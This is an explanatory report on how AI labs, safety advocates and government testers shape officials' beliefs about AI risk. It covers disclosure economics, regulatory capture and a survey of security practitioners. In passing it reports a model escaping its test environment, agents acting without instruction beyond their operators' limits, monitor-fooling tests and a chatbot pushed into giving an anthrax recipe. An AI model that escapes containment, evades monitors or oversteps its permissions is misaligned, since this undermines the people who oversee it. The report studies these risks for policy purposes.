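# How AI companies shape what governments believe about AI risk, and whether safety advocates can change it

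## Where governments get their information about advanced AI

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To decide sensibly whether to regulate the labs, test their models or leave them alone, governments need to know what the models can do and whether people can keep them under control. The labs hold most of this information and governments can't easily check it, a situation economists call an information asymmetry.

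The labs also have a stake in what officials conclude. A company has a reason to understate a danger if it expects strict rules to cost it money, and may have a reason to overstate it if it expects the rules to hurt its smaller rivals more. Safety advocates are people and groups that press governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and do not act for a frontier lab. They try to give officials a different account of the risks, usually with less inside knowledge and less money than the labs have.

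### What a lab knows before release

AI companies typically keep a new model in-house for months before the public can use it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the leading school mathematics contest but would not release it for months (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). In the meantime, staff keep testing the model and may use it on the company's own code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can also give a model permissions that no customer gets, such as the power to change company code or start a training run (the long computation that produces a new model).

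Before release, only the lab knows how the training run went, how the model scored on internal tests, what it did that nobody had asked for, and what the company plans to do with it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) proposed a list of what companies should tell outsiders. It includes the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long those models run without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool its own monitors. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what a company must disclose about it.

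Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis. They have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US regulators keep inspectors on site, and with drugs, where companies file trial protocols before testing starts. They also describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know what exists before it can ask about it, but has no reliable way to find out without the power to ask.

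Recent state laws give governments slightly more information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to provide regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Companies must also report serious incidents, within 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. But the state doesn't get the test data behind the summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for independent verification.

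AI Frontiers' 2025 description of American policymakers as "flying blind" now looks too strong. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, an outside evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But Anthropic chose to publish its results, and Rein needed its permission to do his work.

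### How facts reach officials

Officials learn about AI in at least nine ways.

- Companies brief them. In September 2026 President Trump had nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to lunch to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.
- Labs publish safety reports, often called system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos are an example.
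- Government scientists test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.
- Advisers and staff bring in what they learned elsewhere. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, has doubled as the Prime Minister's AI adviser and once led the governance team at OpenAI.
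- Legislators hold hearings and can compel testimony. After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey promised enough subpoenas to require "new forests", a remark that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) quote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- Journalists dig things up. Press reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked two labs to withhold new models from British testers led to questions for Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the next month (The Indian Express covered his answers in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).
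- Constituents complain and vote. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted.
- Campaigners and policy nonprofits write briefings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short booklet for policymakers, includes questions to put to anyone who proposes an AI policy.
- Officials use AI themselves. A legislator who asks a chatbot to summarize a bill learns something first-hand about a released model with its safeguards on, and nothing about its unreleased successor.

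The nine routes are not independent. A journalist, a campaigner and a Senate aide who warn about a model's hacking skills may all have read the same system card. The routes that depend least on the labs are constituents' experience of jobs and electricity bills, outside research on released models, and leaks. That is one reason *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, called for legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers as well as mandatory disclosure.

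Government testing seems the obvious way around the problem, and two bodies matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it examines models before and after release. It moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, in the reorganization that MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

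Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent head, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

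Both bodies get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. A lab can refuse, and in AISI's case a foreign government can object. Narayan made a similar point in October 2026, when he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Some safety advocates are lobbying organizations, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which commented on CAISI's creation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Others are research groups that write for officials, grassroots campaigners, former lab employees, or individual scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on AISI's advisory board. They disagree on what to worry about, as do the other people who send officials proposals. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five plans from industry,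 civil society, academia and government. It found different assumptions about which risks matter and no consensus on which techniques reduce them.

### What "the government believes" can mean

A government is a great many people who disagree, so "the government believes AI is dangerous" is shorthand for one of four things.

A government's "belief" about AI risk may refer to an official's private view. Outsiders can't observe that view, and second-hand accounts of it deserve some suspicion. People who say a ministry secretly agrees with them have usually spoken to the insiders most like themselves, and those insiders have a reason to sound sympathetic.

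A government's "belief" about AI risk may refer to a public statement, which an official makes with an audience in mind. It may also mean an agency's assessment, which is the written judgment of its staff in, for example, a test report or technical guidance. Or it may mean an enacted rule, such as a law or order, which legislators can vote for while holding quite different beliefs about the danger.

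The words governments use for AI often don't reflect what officials believe about it. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times, the order was meant to improve the public image of an unpopular technology. It is therefore very weak evidence of what anyone in the White House thinks AI can do, even though researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people.

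The mission statement on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the center to addressing "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not list loss of human control among its examples. Yet in October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for dealing with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that escape their operators' control. The agencies' technical staff evidently take the problem seriously, but the practices are voluntary, as ExecutiveGov noted in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

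In Britain, an AISI letter published in September 2026 said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

The public may also never see an assessment. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention, but outsiders can't tell who is right without the reports.

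### Loss of control and the risks next to it

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Takeover risk is the chance of the extreme form of this, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will.

Official and expert definitions of loss of control vary, and some are much looser. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, includes situations where oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That wording could cover a failure that engineers later reverse.

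The October guidance sets an even lower bar. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count, because the agent was following somebody's instructions. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment and is shut down an hour later has caused a control incident, even though nobody has lost control of it in the stricter sense and the incident falls far short of a takeover.

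Cyber misuse, biological misuse and job losses often come up in the same speeches. In the first two, a person uses AI to do harm, while in the third the AI does what its owner wants and someone else loses a job. Testers can measure misuse directly. The New York Times watched AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for weaponized anthrax. Labor statistics can eventually show much of AI's effect on jobs. But nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the case that one could happen has to rest on smaller incidents, trends in capability and theoretical argument.

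An official can therefore accept one of these risks and doubt another without contradiction. When Narayan joined the cabinet in July 2026, he wrote in a post that the risks of AI were real and named "jobs" and "the pace of change" (quoted in ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*), but we can't infer his view of AI takeover from those remarks.

The Federation of American Scientists traces such differences to three views of AI. Some people think it is mostly hype, some think it is powerful but "normal" and will spread over decades, and some expect systems that exceed human abilities. A policymaker with the second view can take AI-assisted hacking seriously and treat it as a problem for better defenses to solve. An incident can also involve both security and control. If an agent breaks into an outside computer without being told to, an official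 who classifies this only as a cyber incident may become no more worried about control.

### Access, influence and how to tell them apart

The labs have access to officials. Semafor reported that the White House said it had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic about its 2026 framework for testing new models. Smaller developers complained to Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private. Their concern is regulatory capture, in which public rules come to serve the industry they govern.

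Labs and advocates have influence when an official's belief, public position or decision changes and would not have changed without them. A meeting alone does not show that. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI publicly asked policymakers for more money and support for the American testing center. In November, the Associated Press still put the center's budget at $10 million.

The test is harder to apply when advocates get what they wanted. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Any advocate who had lobbied for the money could claim credit, but the Treasury might well have paid it without any lobbying. The announcement followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and it came two days after organizations around the world had shut down websites because AI had found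 critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of how governments learn about advanced AI. Theory can show when an official ought to believe an interested company, though real officials may not behave that way. Surveys and interviews record what officials are willing to say they believe and whom they say they heard it from. Hearing lists, meeting logs and lobbying filings are good evidence of who had access to officials, but not of who influenced them. Tests of models can check a lab's claims, but results from before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the world, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarized in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Field experiments, which randomly assign real officials to receive some information or not, come closest to showing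 what would have happened otherwise, but they suit small, countable outcomes better than a one-time decision by a president. Campaigners' own records describe in detail who said what to whom, but campaigners have a strong incentive to count a friendly meeting as a success. A case report reconstructs a single decision from documents and testimony and tests rival explanations against them. It can make one explanation much more likely than the others, but it can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

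## What theory says an official can learn from an interested company

Economists have studied for more than forty years what a decision-maker can learn from someone who knows more and wants something different. Their models fit a meeting between an official and a lab fairly well. The lab knows more about how dangerous a new AI model is, the official decides whether to restrict it, and the lab usually wants a looser rule than the official would choose with the same facts. But the economic models assume that both sides reason carefully and allow for each other's motives, which a legislator with twenty minutes for a briefing may not be able to do.

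### Claims that nobody can check

In the simplest case, the lab can say anything without expense or penalty, and the official cannot verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an official can learn from it when the official knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the official wants rules as strict as the danger warrants. The lab wants rules 10 points looser. If the official believed precise figures, a lab whose danger level was 60 would report 50. The official would expect this, so precise figures would be worthless.

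A cruder report can still be honest. If the lab says only whether the danger is above or below 70, the official sets strictness at the middle of the range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". When the danger is exactly 70, the lab wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers "below" when the danger is lower and "above" when it is higher, so it tells the truth. If the lab wants rules only 5 points looser than the official does, it can credibly report three grades of danger. If it wants them at least 25 points looser, the official learns nothing from it.

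Crawford and Sobel proved that this kind of talk always sorts the facts into ranges, and that it conveys more information when the two sides' aims are closer. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, full honesty is possible when the two sides' interests coincide, and nothing useful gets through when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

The interests of labs and officials partly overlap. No lab wants its model to cause a catastrophe, but a lab may accept more risk than an official would to avoid a six-month delay. So an official can probably learn from conversation alone whether a lab thinks a danger is extreme, but much less about whether the lab thinks it is moderate or fairly serious. Vagueness is also poor evidence of dishonesty, because a vague answer may be the most precise one the official has reason to believe.

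### Reading a company's silence

Labs can also prove some things, for instance by handing over test records. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, models in which a company can withhold information but cannot lie. Laws can move a company along that range. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes lying more expensive but doesn't require a lab to disclose everything it knows.

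When a company can't lie, officials can learn from its silence. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable, and Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year. Imagine ten labs whose models have danger scores from 1 to 10. If none of them publishes its score, an official assumes each has the average, 5.5, so the labs with scores of 5 or less gain by publishing. The average among the silent labs then rises to 8, so the labs at 6 and 7 publish too, and this continues until only the lab at 10 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, governments wouldn't need disclosure laws, because skeptical officials would get the facts anyway.

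This argument depends on the official knowing that the lab has a result to hide. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that a company can keep bad results hidden if it might have no information at all. If danger scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there is a 50% chance that a given lab never ran the relevant test, the official can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a bad score or has no score. The official's best estimate for a silent lab is then about 59. Every lab with a worse score stays quiet, so about 41% of the labs that ran the test conceal their results, and the official treats a lab that scored 95 as if it had scored 59. If the chance that a lab never ran the test falls to 20%, the share that conceals falls to about 31%.

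Governments are in a similar position with unreleased models, since they often don't know which tests a lab ran, or how many times. A lab that ran twenty tests could publish the five most flattering without saying anything false. If labs had to list every test they run, including those with unpublished results, officials could draw conclusions from the missing results.

Experience with consumer goods supports Dye's account more than pure unraveling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how buyers choose among AI systems of uncertain quality, notes that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy foods often don't. Mandatory labels change what people buy. The study predicts the same selectivity from AI suppliers, who can advertise good benchmark scores and under-report safety risks.

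Companies also choose when to disclose. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models firms whose investors don't know whether or when the firm has learned something. Bad news about the market prompts firms to release their own information immediately, while good news slows them down, so negative announcements cluster. If AI labs behave like these firms, a lab that has been withholding news of an embarrassing incident should be more willing to report it just after a competitor has reported one.

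### Tests that the company designs

Even if an official requires a company to publish every result in full, the company can influence the decision without lying or hiding anything if it chooses which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but may choose how to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can nevertheless design an investigation that gets 60% of defendants convicted.

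The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose an official thinks that 30% of new models are dangerous and restricts any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 20%. Without a test, the official restricts all of them. The lab then designs a test that passes every safe model and 58.3% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because it gives testers too little time or leaves out tools that a skilled attacker would use. The official knows both pass rates.

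Out of 1,000 models, 700 are safe, and all 700 pass. Of the 300 dangerous models, 175 pass and 125 fail. So 875 models pass, or 87.5%, and the chance that one of them is dangerous is 175 in 875, which is exactly 20%. The official allows the release of the models that passed and restricts the 12.5% that failed. The lab now releases 87.5% of its models instead of none, even though the official has made no mistake in reasoning.

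The official has also gained nothing. Someone who draws the line at 20% treats releasing a dangerous model as four times as bad as restricting a safe one. By that measure, restricting everything does 700 units of harm, one for each safe model. Relying on the lab's test does four units of harm for each of the 175 dangerous models released, which is also 700.

The official could also use an independent test that flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the lab's test stays the same, the independent test flags 105 dangerous and 35 safe models among the 875 that passed the lab's test. A model that passed is then 75% likely to be dangerous if flagged and about 9.5% likely if not. The official restricts the flagged models, which reduces the number of dangerous models released from 175 to 70.

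That figure overstates the benefit of the independent test, because a lab that expected it would change its own test. Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck (2021) studied this kind of problem, in which someone else has fixed some of the tests in a series, in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials*. One of their examples is a drug trial with several phases, some of them set by the US Food and Drug Administration. In the AI example, the lab would now do better to run no test. A model that the independent test didn't flag would have about a 15% chance of being dangerous, so the official would release every such model, 785 in all, compared with 735 before.

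| What the official relies on, per 1,000 models | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models restricted | Cost to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| The lab's test | 875 | 175 | 0 | 700 |
| The lab's test and the independent test | 735 | 70 | 35 | 315 |
| The independent test only | 785 | 120 | 35 | 515 |

The lab's best design yields slightly more releases, about 798. The lab gives about a fifth of models an all-clear so strong that the official would ignore a later flag, and leaves the rest to the independent test. The official's loss stays at 515. Outside testing therefore still helps a good deal, but less than the failures it catches in the first year would suggest, before the labs have adjusted to it.

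A lab has less to gain from a soft test if it sincerely believes its models are safer than the official thinks. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* extends the theory to cases where the two sides start from different beliefs. If the lab in the example believes that only 10% of its models are dangerous, it expects a perfect test to clear 90% of them and the soft test to clear about 96%. A lab that shares the official's estimate expects 70% and 87.5%. An official can therefore learn something about what a lab believes from its willingness to submit to a demanding test, though a lab can be confident and wrong.

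### Informants who disagree

Officials can also listen to several interested parties. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between informants can make up for an official's lack of sophistication. If some informed party would always gain by exposing facts that another left out, the official can wait to hear all sides without having to work out anyone's motives.

But the rival has to know the omitted facts and be able to prove them. Most safety advocates have never seen a lab's internal results, so they can tell an official that something may be missing, but not what. Former employees and outside evaluators are better placed. So are competing labs, which may recognize a weak test because they have run similar ones. But a lab that expects the same scrutiny has a reason to keep quiet.

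Theorists disagree about whether more companies means better information. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) models candidates who reveal selected facts about their own quality to someone choosing the best of them. It proves a limit on how much the chooser loses because of this selectivity, provided that the candidates' qualities are independent of one another. This result is reassuring for a ministry choosing a supplier, but less useful for judging whether every candidate is too dangerous to use.

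Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, reach a gloomier conclusion about approval decisions. They mention loss of human control over AI as a possible application. In their model, the firms know whether an innovation is good for society and the regulator doesn't. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so they recommend approval whenever they would profit from it, which gives the regulator little reason to believe them. The established firm already makes money, so its advice is more credible, but it won't recommend a good innovation that a competitor would dominate. As more firms compete, the regulator learns less. A regulator who cares mainly about avoiding harm approves almost nothing.

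The two results differ partly because the firms in Callander and Li's model can only make claims. Callander and Li say that their model doesn't cover cases where firms can supply hard information about outcomes. AI policy involves both situations. A lab can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but nobody can yet demonstrate that a much more capable successor would stay under control. Competition should therefore improve officials' understanding of hacking more than their understanding of takeover risk.

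### Lobbying that changes nobody's mind

In all these models, lobbying is an attempt to change a belief. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that much of it is instead a subsidy to allies. Legislators care about many issues but have small staffs. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote lets a friendly legislator do more work on the lobbyist's issue, which may change the bill even if nobody changes their mind.

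This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which would be odd if they were only trying to persuade. Safety advocates, too, might achieve more by spending twenty hours helping a worried senator's office write a workable bill than by spending the same time with a skeptic. Under the definition of influence used so far, that help counts as influence if it changes a decision, even if it changes no one's beliefs.

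A company can also benefit from giving officials too much information. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, described in 2010 how US agencies lose control of rulemaking when interested parties bury them in technical detail. An agency that doesn't respond to significant comments risks losing in court, and a company that leaves a point out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later. Both rules encourage enormous filings. Officials spend their time on the points that the best-staffed parties raise, and public-interest groups that can't keep up drop out.

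Wagner's argument gives a reason to doubt that disclosure always helps. Some system cards now run to hundreds of pages. Even if a lab publishes that much because it sincerely wants to be open, an office with one technology staffer will read only the summary, which the lab also wrote.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler proposed the best-known theory of what goes wrong between industries and governments. In a 1971 article quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), he concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Licensing rules, for example, can protect existing firms by keeping new ones out.

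Some cases involve plain corruption. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. Investigators found that its staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from drilling companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports.

Capture doesn't require corruption. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad policies that industry didn't cause and good policies that industry successfully lobbied for, but it includes rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too weak. Capture in this sense is hard to prove, because one has to establish what would have happened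 without the lobbying and what the public interest was. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for the paper in early 2024 named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

Most of those experts didn't think that American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. Some later researchers are more confident. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. They found 249 cases, according to a summary published by the research group AIAL. Press coverage of those events therefore contained many reports of behavior associated with capture, but the count doesn't measure how often that behavior changed a policy, which is the other half of Wei and colleagues' definition.

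### Do labs exaggerate danger or play it down?

An official who knows which way a company leans can correct for it. With AI labs, people disagree about the direction.

The traditional suspicion is that companies play down danger to avoid rules. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. One described companies trying to shift obligations from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that build products on them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a game-theory analysis, found that a weak safety requirement aimed only at those downstream businesses can make products less safe than no requirement would.

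*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler version, in which labs talk a great deal about danger and use that talk to argue for voluntary rules. Labs present their safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes self-regulation look sufficient. They also call the science of testing young, which makes binding law look premature. When California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless, and Amodei could be right whatever his motive, because a young science is a poor basis for detailed rules.

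Labs also face the opposite charge, that they exaggerate danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups. Some academics have made related arguments. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that powerful organizations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape whatever AI-specific rules legislatures pass. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that some academics thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI favored private companies over open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

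The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in an old economists' story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because they sell alcohol illegally on Sundays. Safety advocates, in this account, can be sincere and still provide cover for companies that want to keep competitors out.

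Callander and Li recount one precedent from the 1930s, when RCA, which dominated AM radio, told American regulators that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM and with television. Nobody could test the claim, the regulators restricted FM, and the public waited more than a decade for a better technology. But RCA was warning about other people's product, while a frontier lab that calls its own model dangerous invites restrictions on its own sales first. The lab benefits only if the rules hurt its rivals more or if the warning is good publicity.

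The labs' record on legislation also counts against the charge that they exaggerate danger to get strict rules. SB 1047 applied only to the largest companies, and AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes large parts of the tech industry fighting it as hard as they could. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The labs therefore don't all lean the same way, and an official who applies the same correction to all of them will be wrong about some.

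A desire for publicity explains exaggeration better than a desire for strict rules does. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also saying that the model is extremely capable. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave access to about 50 selected organizations. In *Security expert*, Crilly (2026) reported for the Washington Examiner that one specialist called the company's warnings "pure hype". In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also suspected exaggeration, and quoted a friend who thought outsiders couldn't separate real concern from marketing. Marcus took this as an argument for government oversight, which seems right because skeptics and believers both need someone else to check the claim.

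Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* argues that Amodei is probably sincere, that the threat is probably real and that Anthropic benefited anyway. It points out that the limited release cost the company revenue, and that Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that the model had escaped its test environment and publicized how it did so. The revenue argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation, and investors might pay more for a company with a famous model than the lost sales were worth. But the article is right that a motive to say something doesn't make it false. The AI Security Institute's own findings on Mythos were better evidence about the threat than any theory of Amodei's motives.

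People who accuse others of capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including ones from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. An investor in startups has reasons to dislike rules that would be expensive for startups. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted in 2023 that some of the large labs' challengers were themselves asking governments to step in.

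Much of this dispute conflates claims about how powerful a model is, how well the lab controls it, and what the law should require. In the same briefing, a lab can have a reason to exaggerate the model's power, be too optimistic about its own control, and resist binding legal requirements. An official should probably discount a lab's boasts about capability somewhat and its assurances about control more, and pay particular attention when it admits something that costs it money.

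### What to expect from the evidence

If these theories are roughly right, lobbying records should show companies and advocates mostly meeting people who already sympathize with them, and the number of meetings should be a poor predictor of which officials changed their minds. Labs should disclose more after a competitor's bad news. Outside testers should find problems that the labs' own tests missed, especially where the lab chose the conditions. Some of that advantage should fade as labs learn what the outsiders look for.

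The effects of safety advocates' briefings should be hard to see. In the worked example, evidence that lowers an official's estimate of danger from 30% to 21% changes no decision, while a further drop of one point changes all of them. An advocate might therefore persuade many officials to worry more without changing any votes, until an incident raises those officials' estimates past the threshold. Advocates should also have more influence when they offer proof, or tell officials which test to demand, than when they offer another opinion about the future.

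Theory can't establish how large any of these effects is, because the results depend on numbers that the modeler picks. If the official in the example had set the threshold at 10%, the lab's test could have passed only about 26% of dangerous models, not 58%. If the official had instead started out thinking that 15% of models were dangerous, the official would have released every model without a test.

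## Surveys and interviews: what officials believe and whom they heard it from

How much a briefing can achieve depends on what the official already believes. In the economists' models, an official who starts out believing that 15% of new AI models are dangerous acts quite differently from one who starts at 30%. A few researchers have asked real officials what they believe. The available surveys cover only Americans, and they contain more evidence about what officials think than about who persuaded them.

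### What national security practitioners expect

The most detailed answers about loss of control come from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people with experience in fields such as defense, intelligence, diplomacy, cybersecurity and technology policy. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for answering more than 70 questions. Sixteen participants answered in an interview and the rest online.

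Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of these had served in the Pentagon, a third in White House offices and 17% in Congress. The results combine current officials with former ones, who may be franker but no longer make government decisions.

The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so the respondents had no shared view that could be reported as the national security community's.

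The survey also found that about a quarter of respondents see at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. That is hard to reconcile with the answers about control, especially since *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, describes the earlier question as being about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Many respondents may think people could permanently lose control of AI without mass deaths, but it seems more likely that some had a milder event in mind, such as a single system that nobody can shut off, or people gradually handing over decisions. When respondents ranked threats to national security, 39% put the gradual handover in their top three, compared with 72% for misuse by adversaries.

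The institute's best-known result is that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. One question was how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. The 61% is a share of the only 56 people who gave concrete answers to both this question and the one about the likelihood of catastrophe. Of these, about 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower.

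The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, less than a third of the 111 surveyed. It also includes people whose two answers fell in the same range, such as 1% to 5%, and who may think the risk is well below their limit. So the survey shows that a substantial number of experienced people think the country is running a risk they consider unacceptable, but not that most respondents do.

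The institute also misstated other results when it publicized them. The press release says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that it would happen, according to Mauro's write-up, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A congressional aide who relied on either account would misunderstand what respondents believed.

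The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocate, supported the survey as a project partner. It also hosts the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, called the survey a "wake up call for policymakers". But the think tank's policy leaves the conclusions to the authors, and the respondents were divided, with 29% leaning toward speed over safety and 32% toward safety over speed.

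Self-selection is a bigger concern than the survey's funding. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI important. Recruiting more people through the same networks would probably not remove this bias, although the foreword suggests that surveying more than 100 experts guarded against it. The sample largely omits officials who have barely thought about AI, whose views a first briefing might change most.

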